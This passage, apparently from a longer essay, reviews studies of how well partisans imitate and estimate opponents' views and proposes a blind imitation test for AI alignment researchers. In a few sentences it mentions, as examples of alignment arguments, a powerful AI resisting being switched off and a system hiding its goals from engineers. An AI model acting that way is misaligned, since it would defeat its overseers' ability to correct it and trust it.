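| Vegans writing as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans writing as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents writing as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters writing as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers writing as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
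| Remainers writing as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

Judged by the absolute criterion, vegans understand non-vegans badly, while non-vegans understand vegans well. Judged by the relative criterion, the two groups do equally well. The difference comes from the raters:

1. Vegans gave genuine vegan reasons an average of 6.00, so the relative threshold for imitating a vegan was 6. That is also the absolute threshold, so both pass rates are 71%.
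2. Non-vegans gave genuine non-vegan reasons an average of only 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree".
3. An imitation of a non-vegan therefore needed only a 4 to pass the relative test, but still needed a 6 to pass the absolute one.

Non-vegans had no strong feelings about most of the reasons they read, including those from other non-vegans, so the low absolute score reflects their indifference rather than ignorance on the vegans' part.

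The relative criterion has its own weakness, because rounding makes it sensitive to tiny differences. If non-vegans had rated their own side's reasons 0.02 points higher on average, the threshold would have been 5 instead of 4, and the vegans' pass rate would probably have been well below 71%. The average ratings are more reliable. They show that the imitations were almost as good as genuine reasons on veganism and Brexit, but clearly worse on vaccines. (There is also a small puzzle in the vaccine results. An average of 5.57 rounds to 6, so the vaccine supporters' two pass rates should be identical.)

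Skeptics in the alignment dispute may resemble the non-vegans. People can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe for different reasons, and Thorstad's differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's. If skeptics rated each other's arguments, they might agree with only some of them. A concerned researcher could then write an excellent imitation of one skeptic and get a low score from the others.

Brand and colleagues found no evidence that either side of a dispute was better at imitating its opponents, apart from the veganism result on the absolute criterion. They leave open whether the overall pass rates are impressive. A rate of 54% would be excellent if genuine reasons passed 55% of the time, but poor if they passed 90%.

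### Who writes the better imitations

People whose imitations passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, and more likely to say that those opponents had good reasons. Brand and colleagues measured this only for veganism and Brexit, because the vaccine reasons came from an earlier study that didn't include these questions.

The connection is weaker than it first appears. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute test disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the relative criterion the figures were 58% and 56%. The absolute test probably separated non-vegans from vegans more than good imitators from bad ones, since non-vegans passed it far more often. Non-vegans have little reason to call vegans immoral, whereas many vegans object to eating animals on moral grounds. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed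 disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

Even where the connection is real, its cause is unclear. Understanding opponents could make people think better of them, or people who already think well of their opponents could try harder to imitate them.

Brand and colleagues found no evidence that people who read a lot about a dispute, or often discuss it with opponents, write better imitations, although they had predicted this. On vaccines, people who said they discussed the subject with opponents at least most months did slightly worse. These habits were self-reported, and someone can spend many hours reading only one side.

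According to Experimental History, committed partisans were as good at imitating the other party as lukewarm ones, and the politics of people's friends, family and home state made little or no difference. Yeomans found that politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments but no better at describing their opponents'. So we should be careful about treating experience as a sign that someone understands the other side. A researcher who has argued about AI risk for ten years may have spent most of that time refining their own case.

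But these findings may not carry over to technical disputes. Someone who has never read about veganism can guess that vegans object to killing animals, so reading about it adds little. Hardly anyone could guess the distinction between outer and inner alignment, so imitating an opponent well in a dispute about alignment probably requires some reading, even if further reading soon stops helping.

### Why views about alignment would be harder to imitate

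A reason in the British study could be as simple as "I am scared of needles", which a writer can know without knowing anything else about the people who give it. MIRI's case is a chain of argument in which each step depends on others. A skeptic posing as a MIRI researcher could write that a powerful AI would resist being switched off, and MIRI's researchers would agree. But the skeptic may wrongly think these researchers expect it to resist out of a fear of death. Judges could not find this mistake in a list of separate reasons, but they might find it in a long answer, because the writer would have to explain why a system trained to be helpful would object to being switched off.

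The question that judges answer also affects the result. Brand and colleagues had judges rate their agreement because they wanted to reward writers who knew the reasons opponents commonly give, rather than those who could construct the best argument. This makes it harder to pass with a steelman that nobody on the other side uses, but it also penalizes an accurate account of an unusual view. For example, Christiano is worried about alignment but found MIRI's argument for a sharp left turn too vague to accept, so a perfect imitation of him could score badly with judges from MIRI.

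Asking judges who is sincere has the opposite problem, because they may look for clues unrelated to the argument. The British researchers edited out some of these clues, such as one writer's description of vaccine opponents as "idiots". But this made the imitations more convincing than what people had actually written, so the pass rates overstate how well people could impersonate an opponent without help.

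Motivation may explain some of the insults. The British writers received £1.75 however well they did. The American writers could earn a bonus for being believed, and Experimental History reports that obvious sarcasm was rare. Researchers who describe their rivals in print write mostly for readers who share their views and may enjoy a caricature.

### Arguing the other side to reduce hostility

Gamba and colleagues used the exercise to reduce hostility rather than to measure accuracy. They recruited 203 participants from an American university's courses and volunteer pool. Participants wrote an essay or debated in an anonymous online chat, arguing either their own position or the opposite one on issues that included abortion, student debt and support for Ukraine. Each debate paired two people who agreed with each other, one of whom pretended to disagree.

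Before and after the activity, participants rated how warmly they felt toward people on each side of the issue. The researchers used the lower of the two ratings, which is normally the rating for opponents. The table shows the share of participants whose rating had risen, immediately afterward and about two weeks later.

| Activity | Warmer immediately | Warmer about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
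| Wrote for the other side | 60% | 38% |
| Debated for the other side | 44% | 52% |
| Wrote for their own side | 38% | 29% |
| Debated for their own side | 41% | 36% |

Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing for the other side reduced hostility most at first, while debating for it had a more lasting effect. The evidence for this difference is weak. Only 13 people who wrote for the other side answered the later survey, and the differences in hostility between the four groups could be due to chance. The researchers also ran all the debates before the writing sessions, which they held in the fall of 2024, around the time of a presidential election.

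Most of each participant's bonus depended on judges finding them both persuasive and sincere. Those who succeeded did not become noticeably friendlier than those who failed. So people may benefit from trying to argue an opponent's case even if they do it badly, and a drop in hostility is not good evidence that they now understand the opponent. The judges tried to identify the pretenders, but Gamba and colleagues do not report how often judges believed the pretenders compared with the sincere participants. That comparison would measure how accurately the pretenders represented the other side.

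Arguing the other side also changed some people's minds. Immediately afterward, 68% of those who wrote for the other side and 48% of those who debated for it had moved toward it, and much of this change lasted. A similar exercise with alignment researchers would need to record their views beforehand, because a skeptic who became more worried while writing as a concerned researcher might otherwise look like someone who had understood that side all along.

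### A test for alignment researchers

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, skeptics and concerned participants listed each other's best arguments, but no blind judges checked the lists. A better test could work like this:

1. Researchers from both camps record their own views on alignment difficulty, separately from their forecasts of catastrophe.
2. Each writes about 1,000 words on why alignment will or will not be hard, once sincerely and once as a member of a clearly defined opposing group, such as MIRI's researchers.
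3. Each then answers follow-up questions on both essays in an anonymous chat with someone from the group that the essay speaks for.
4. An editor removes insults and identifying details from every essay and chat, genuine or not, by the same rules.
5. Experts from the group that the essay speaks for, who don't know who wrote it, guess whether the author is sincere. They also mark any step in the argument that their side would not take.
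6. The organizers compare the imitations' results with those of the genuine answers.

Experimental History suggests a length of 1,000 words but warns that people might struggle to sound convincing at that length even about their own beliefs. Questioning participants has a similar drawback, since it may make everyone look suspicious. Answers from people who really hold the view would show how serious these problems are.

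Some of the questions should be about evidence that the imitated group has not yet discussed. A concerned researcher posing as Narayanan or Kapoor can look up what they have written about strong AGI, but not how they would react to that evidence.

Writers would also need to work without AI tools. The American party experiment predated ChatGPT, and Gamba and colleagues let participants use language models to prepare. A model could now imitate a MIRI researcher well for someone who had never read MIRI's work, so the organizers would have to supervise both the writing and the chat.

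Expert judges would be more likely than ordinary readers to notice technical mistakes, but they might also recognize who wrote an answer. Alignment is a small field, and a judge who has read Yudkowsky for years may be able to tell from the prose whether an answer is his. Editing can remove only some of these clues. The organizers could also get genuine answers from less famous members of each camp, and discard any judgment in which the judge thinks they know the author.

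The test also needs a few imitations that ought to fail, perhaps written by people who have read only one news article about the dispute. If the judges accepted these as readily as the researchers' imitations, the organizers would know that the test was too easy or the judges too trusting. Without this check, a result like the American readers' 50% accuracy would be hard to interpret.

Such an experiment needs a manageable number of judgments. Suppose judges see equal numbers of genuine answers and imitations, so that guessing would make them right half the time. If their true accuracy were 70%, about 50 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. If it were 60%, the experiment would need about 200. Twenty experts could provide 200 by reading ten answers each, though the organizers would want more judgments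 than that, because those by the same expert or about the same author are not fully independent.

The steps that judges mark could be more useful than the overall score. If concerned researchers regularly failed because they wrote that powerful AI is centuries away, skeptics could correct that in a sentence. A short correction would probably not be enough if the researchers could not explain why skeptics expect ordinary engineering to catch a system that hides its goals.

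## Psychological studies of what people think their opponents believe

Someone who can write a convincing paragraph in an opponent's voice may still misjudge how many opponents believe it, or how strongly. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these misjudgments for decades, mostly among Americans who disagree about politics. People usually know which way each side leans but exaggerate the distance between the sides, an error called false polarization. They also tend to overestimate how much of the public agrees with them, which is known as false consensus. Learning the true figures changes these beliefs but reduces hostility much less. Nearly all of this research used students or the general public, so it suggests which mistakes alignment researchers might make, but not how often they make them.

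### How far apart people think the two sides are

In 1986, white pursuers chased Michael Griffith, a young Black man, through the Howard Beach neighborhood of New York City, and a passing car hit and killed him. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, gave a summary of the case to 59 Stanford students: 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 who placed themselves in the middle. The students rated the truth of 12 disputed statements, such as that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic, or that Griffith had taken cocaine that night. They also rated the accuracy of the lawyers' closing statements. They then estimated the average answers of the liberals and the conservatives in the study. The table shows the gap between the two groups on a 100-point scale.

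| What the students judged | Actual gap | Liberals' estimate | Conservatives' estimate | Neutral students' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disputed statements | 8.9 | 36.5 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| The prosecution's closing statement | 14.7 | 48.1 | 39.9 | 45.6 |
| The defense's closing statement | 28.8 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 40.4 |

The students, including the conservatives among them, expected the average conservative to side with the pursuers more than any of the 20 conservatives actually did. Neutral students also exaggerated the gap between the two sides, so people can make this mistake without belonging to either one.

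The estimates are similar in every row, although the actual gap in the last row is three times the gap in the first. The students seem to have assumed that liberals and conservatives would be far apart on every question. As a result, the gap ratio (perceived distance divided by actual distance) was more than 4 where the groups nearly agreed, but only 1.4 to 1.7 where they disagreed most.

In a second study, Robinson and colleagues asked psychology students about abortion. Of the 22 who were strongly pro-life, 82% accepted that restricting abortion would cause more deaths from illegal abortions. Strongly pro-choice students guessed that only 25% of the pro-life students would accept this, and the pro-life students themselves guessed 41%. But both sides slightly underestimated how much they disagreed about possible benefits of restrictions, such as wider use of birth control.

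*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. In the study, 2,212 Americans filled out a questionnaire about moral values, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants correctly expected liberals to care more about compassion and fairness, and conservatives to care more about loyalty, authority and purity, but they overestimated these differences.

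The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra (2016) compared voters' own positions with voters' estimates of where "typical" Democrats and Republicans stood. The issues included immigration and the capital gains tax, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. People again thought the public was more divided than it was, and they made larger errors about the other party than about their own. The sample was nationally representative, so unusual volunteers are less likely to explain the result.

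*False polarization*, a review by Fernbach and Van Boven (2021), reports that in four decades of American national surveys, the perceived distance between Democrats and Republicans was typically about twice the actual distance. The perceived distance grew along with the actual distance over that period, so people were not simply repeating an outdated stereotype.

The errors can be much larger for extreme views. In 2024, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, More in Common asked Americans whether violence against the other party was now justified. According to The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party "the Enemy"?*, Democrats guessed that 47% of Republicans would say yes and independents guessed 38%, but only 13% of Republicans did.

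### How much of the error comes from the survey itself

Careless survey answers can make people seem to overestimate how common a rare opinion is. Suppose that a fifth of the Democrats in that survey had picked a number between 0 and 100 at random, while the rest knew that the answer was 13%. The random guesses would average about 50, so the overall average would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 13, or about 20%. This would account for 7 of the 34 points of error. More than 90% of respondents would have to guess at random to account for the whole error.

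The political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that Americans thought 32% of Democratic supporters were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the real figure was 6%. Americans also thought 38% of Republican supporters earned more than $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. In an abstract quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Polarization in your head* (2016), Ahler and Sood report experiments showing that people believed their answers and weren't just giving them as insults. The experiments also showed that the errors were specific to the parties and did not come from general trouble with numbers.

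A more serious objection is that researchers usually ask about the "typical" or "average" member of a group. Robinson and colleagues worried that some students described the most distinctive member instead. In online convenience samples, Dias and colleagues found smaller exaggerations when people placed 20 imagined party members on a scale instead of guessing one number. In their nationally representative sample of 2,069 people, who all used the 20-member method, people did not exaggerate the other party's position on average. On an 11-point scale, Democrats' mean error about the average Republican's extremity was −0.07 points, and Republicans' mean error about the average Democrat's was 0.02. Many individuals still made large errors, but they underestimated the other party's extremity about as often as they overestimated it.

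But people in the same sample still saw each party as much more uniform than it was, and were nearly as wrong about their own party as about the other. In the abstract of a talk, *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans’ attitudes*, Yphtach Lelkes says that inattentive participants, as well as the usual form of question, inflated earlier estimates of extremity. The evidence that people see a rival group as too uniform is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misjudge its average view.

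All of these studies also assume that people describe their own views accurately. If conservatives at Stanford understated how much they sympathized with the pursuers, their classmates' estimates were less wrong than they appear. Robinson and colleagues had no particular reason to suspect this, but they could not rule it out.

### Engagement and education

In politics, people who care more about a dispute often seem to understand their opponents worse. This matters here because alignment researchers spend their working lives on the subject they disagree about. *Perceived Political Polarization* (2015), by Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, draws on more than 30 years of national surveys and reports that the people who saw the widest gap between the parties were the most likely to say that they had voted, tried to persuade others or given money to a campaign. Ahler and Sood likewise found that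 people more interested in politics made larger errors about who supports each party.

This doesn't prove that engagement causes the errors, since someone who believes the other party is full of extremists has more reason to vote and donate. Engaged people may also know mainly other engaged people, whose views are further apart than most people's, and wrongly assume that the rest of the public is just as divided.

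Education and skill with numbers do not reliably make people better at judging what their opponents believe. More in Common's *The Perception Gap* found that more educated Democrats made larger errors about Republicans, but found no such pattern among Republicans. In the representative sample that Dias and colleagues studied, people who scored highest on a numeracy test placed the average party member about half a point closer to the truth on the 11-point scale than those who scored lowest, but were no better at judging how much party members differed.

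Knowledge of opponents' views may also be limited to particular subjects. *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, a British study from 2025, asked about a proposal to make plane tickets reflect environmental damage. Supporters of the proposal were more aware of opposing opinions on that question, but not across all the topics in the study. A researcher who knows what critics think of interpretability might therefore know little about their views on AI's economic effects.

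Alignment researchers can probably describe their opponents' views better if they have engaged with those opponents and not only with allies. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics had read the concerned side's material and questioned its experts, and they described the concerned side's views somewhat better than the concerned side described theirs. Ten years of working among people who agree with each other might not help in the same way.

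### Where the exaggeration comes from

Robinson and colleagues attribute much of the error to naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is. A naive realist expects any reasonable person with the same facts to agree, and so concludes that anyone who disagrees is reasoning from ideology or self-interest. Someone who thinks ideology determines opponents' views should also expect them to hold the ideological position on every question, without the doubts and exceptions that people notice in their own thinking.

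The Howard Beach study provides some evidence for this. Liberals rated the influence of political ideology on their own judgments at 4.2, and conservatives rated it at 3.7. Both groups rated its influence on other people between 5.1 and 5.7, including people on their own side. The students seem to have seen themselves as exceptions in a dogmatic group. The ratings don't show who was right, because ideology may have influenced each student as much as the others thought, without the student noticing.

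Alignment researchers sometimes explain each other's views in a similar way. A concerned researcher may think that skeptics at AI companies are protecting their salaries, and a skeptic may think that concerned researchers belong to a subculture that rewards alarm. Even if these explanations are partly true, they leave out the arguments the other side gives, and a researcher who relies on them may stop looking for those arguments.

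People also judge groups by their most visible members. Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, found that Americans asked about "Democrats" or the "Republican Party" picture politically engaged people with strong ideologies, although most supporters are not like that. When participants learned this, their hostility fell sharply. The psychologist Anne Wilson argues that news and social media make the problem worse by selecting the most extreme and threatening examples of each side. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that people infer a group's values from the actions of a few members, such as the Republicans who stormed the Capitol after the 2020 election.

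This could also be why the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling. Fernbach and Van Boven add that putting people into categories exaggerates differences between groups and hides differences within them, and that anger makes this kind of thinking worse.

Attributing disagreement to bad motives can have a similar effect. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) surveyed Republicans and Democrats and found that those who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more negatively, but did not rate their own party's motives any differently. The study did not manipulate threat, so a low opinion of the other party could also have caused the feeling of threat. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has reason to feel threatened by the people building it.

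*People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that liberals and conservatives disparage each other's intelligence more than each other's morality. The complaints in the 2022 tournament seem closer to doubts about intelligence than about morality, as some participants thought the other side did not understand the subject.

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that their opponents already know everything relevant. *Political polarization* found that people in Hong Kong and the United States overestimated how many of their opponents had heard of recent news stories. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, meaning that people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. A concerned researcher who has discussed instrumental convergence for years may assume that a skeptical colleague has heard the argument and dismissed it, but Field's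 survey suggests that the colleague may not know the term.

### When people overestimate agreement instead

In 2023, Israelis were divided over their government's plan to change the judicial system. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* asked supporters and opponents how large each camp was. On average, supporters thought that 51% of people favored the plan and 32% opposed it, while opponents thought that 31% favored it and 54% opposed it. The two camps could not both have been the majority, so at least one overestimated its own size. People with extreme views overestimated their own camp the most.

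False consensus depends partly on how people interpret the question. In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, psychologists gave people either a general or a specific version of the same question. Those who answered the general version, which left more room for interpretation, showed more false consensus. They filled in the missing details differently and tended to choose the answer that suited their own interpretation. For example, a researcher who takes "alignment is hard" to mean that nobody has finished solving it will expect nearly everyone to agree. A colleague who takes it to mean that current methods will almost certainly fail will expect much less agreement.

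Contact with people who disagree probably reduces this error. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of Germany's debate about refugees, cites evidence from Wojcieszak and Price that encountering political disagreement made people less likely to overestimate how many others agreed with them. The error also varies between groups. The British study mentions research in Spain in which opponents of a carbon tax overestimated how many people agreed with them, while supporters underestimated it.

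People usually exaggerate differences (false polarization) when researchers ask them about two opposing groups with familiar labels, especially groups that are competing. They more often exaggerate agreement (false consensus) when researchers ask how many people in general share their view, or when the question is vague.

One person can make both mistakes at once. A concerned researcher might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and believe that 60% of her colleagues agree and the other 40% put it at 0.01%. If in fact only 30% agree and the other 70% put it at 1%, she overestimates both how many people share her view and how far the rest are from it. In a survey that covered only the median forecast, she would answer 20% when the correct answer was 1%, so the survey would detect the false consensus but miss the false polarization.

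This may help explain why the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated other people's forecasts. They had to predict the median forecasts of "superforecasters" and "experts", groups defined by their skills rather than their opinions about AI. If they had been asked about "AI skeptics", they might have underestimated the forecasts instead.

### Imagining another person's view, and asking about it

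People often try to understand an opponent by imagining the opponent's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes 25 experiments on whether this makes people more accurate. Some participants had to recognize emotions in photographs, spot fake smiles or detect lies. Others predicted what a partner or stranger thought about films, jokes, activities and various opinions. The researchers told some participants to imagine the other person's perspective. In a separate survey of 336 people, about two thirds expected this instruction to help.

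The instruction did not make predictions more accurate. In nine experiments on predicting another person's preferences and opinions, participants who followed it did slightly worse on one measure of accuracy, by 0.16 standard deviations, and about the same on two others. They relied a little less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues tested a simpler method, asking the other person. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One member of each couple predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent about five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view or asking the partner about half or all of the statements.

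| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking the partner about every statement reduced the average error by about 40%, while imagining the partner's day increased it. But people who had asked were hardly more confident than those who hadn't. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well one person understands another, and a researcher who feels sure of an opponent's view still has good reason to check it.

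Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The researchers had deliberately chosen statements with little connection to one another, so learning a partner's opinion on one was almost no help in predicting their opinion on another. Opinions about alignment are more closely connected. A skeptic who learns that MIRI's researchers think nobody can reliably give an AI *any* chosen goal can also work out why they are unimpressed by proposals for better goals.

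Partners often have similar tastes, so relying less on one's own opinion can make predictions about a partner worse. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted each other better by assuming complete agreement. Opponents disagree, so a concerned researcher who stopped assuming that skeptics shared her fears would usually get closer to their views, even if she learned nothing new about them. Perspective-taking could therefore be more useful in a dispute than it was in these experiments, though it would not tell her which reasons a particular skeptic finds convincing.

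### What happens when people learn the true figures

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, studied a slightly different belief: how people think opponents will react to something their own side does. Some participants read, for example, that their party wanted to make a governor from the other party disclose tax records, and estimated how much members of the other party would dislike this. Others read about the opposing party doing the same kind of thing to their own party, and reported how much they disliked it.

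Both Democrats and Republicans expected more dislike from their opponents than those opponents reported. People made a similar error when Lees and Cikara replaced the parties' names with "Party A" and "Party B", so the error does not require thinking of a particular enemy. But Lees and Cikara found no sign of it in an experiment with 499 people in which one party did something that helped the other. In another experiment, about conflicts between men and women, women overestimated men's displeasure but men judged women's about correctly. The error seems to depend on competition, though not everyone makes it even when groups are competing.

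Lees and Cikara then corrected the mistake in an experiment with 1,122 people:

1. Participants estimated how negatively the other party would react to their own party's action.
2. One group saw only a reminder of its estimates. A second also saw the other party's real average ratings, and a third saw the real ratings for both parties.
3. Everyone rated, from 1 to 100, how far they agreed that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process.

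The second group's ratings were 4.1 points lower than the first group's, and the third group's were 4.6 points lower. The difference between the second and third groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the other party's real ratings lowered a person's final rating by about 2.7 points more for every additional ten points by which they had overestimated that party's negativity.

A week later, 73% of the participants answered a follow-up question about obstruction in general, and the effect was no longer detectable. Lees and Cikara note that the follow-up was probably too small to detect a modest effect. But the immediate result seems fairly solid. *The general fault in our fault lines* repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using local political and social divisions, and broadly confirmed both the original error and the benefit of correcting it.

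Later work makes a lasting benefit look less likely. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (2024), by Nicholas Dias and colleagues, followed 9,810 people and found that their beliefs about the other party changed a great deal from one survey to the next. For many people, these fluctuations would probably overwhelm the effect of a correction within a month. The paper also combined 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and concluded that corrections worked less reliably than researchers had hoped.

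The researchers also gave participants false statistics that made the other party look worse than participants had believed. According to Phys.org's *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), participants accepted the false figures but did not become more hostile or more willing to support political violence. If wrong beliefs about opponents caused much of the hostility, making those beliefs worse should have increased it.

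The apparent conflict between this and the sharp fall in hostility that Druckman and colleagues found may arise because their participants changed whom they were thinking about rather than how they felt about anyone. A person who learns that most Democrats are not activists can feel friendlier toward "Democrats" while disliking committed activists as much as before.

These trials suggest that it is fairly easy to correct alignment researchers' beliefs about what the other side thinks, but that doing so may not change much else. Similarly, skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could describe most of each other's arguments but barely changed their forecasts. The comparison is loose because the political trials measured hostility and suspicion, while the collaboration measured beliefs about AI.

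### How closely the alignment dispute resembles these studies

The alignment dispute has several features that seem to produce false polarization. It has labeled camps, and people outside AI safety often call everyone in the concerned camp "doomers". Its best-known participants hold some of the most extreme views. Someone who had heard only of Yampolskiy and LeCun could easily believe that most researchers are near one end or the other, although many of Field's respondents held more mixed views. The camps also compete over regulation, and Lees and Cikara found errors mainly where groups were competing.

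However, the actual disagreement about AI is much larger than the one about Howard Beach. Liberal and conservative students differed by only 9 points out of 100 in how they interpreted the Howard Beach events, which left plenty of room for exaggeration. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final forecasts did not overlap. Researchers could still exaggerate that gap, but there is less room to do so. They are more likely to exaggerate differences on narrower questions, such as whether current systems are misaligned, on which Narayanan and Kapoor turned out to agree with the *AI 2027* group.

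The dispute also involves far fewer people than American politics does, so a skeptic can read nearly everything MIRI's leaders have published about why they expect alignment to fail. The students in the Howard Beach study had to guess what their classmates thought, with no written record to consult. Researchers may not read their opponents' work, or may read it mainly to find mistakes, but if they disagree about what Yudkowsky believes, they can at least check what he wrote.

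Researchers on the two sides can also talk to each other. Guvensoy (2025) studied Black and white people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. All these groups tended to overestimate how negatively the other group saw them, but members who had more positive contact with the other group were more accurate. This may be partly because people who already have a realistic view of the other group are more willing to meet its members. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* reports that hostility fell in the short term when researchers arranged the contact themselves.

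Many alignment researchers have much more contact with their opponents than the average Leaver has with Remainers. They comment on each other's posts, attend the same workshops and sometimes work in the same buildings. This contact should make them more accurate about the people they talk to, especially if they ask questions, as Shah did when he sent Ngo and Yudkowsky his draft. It should help less with opponents they never meet. A concerned researcher who often argues with Ngo may understand his doubts well but have a poor idea of what a typical machine learning professor thinks about alignment.
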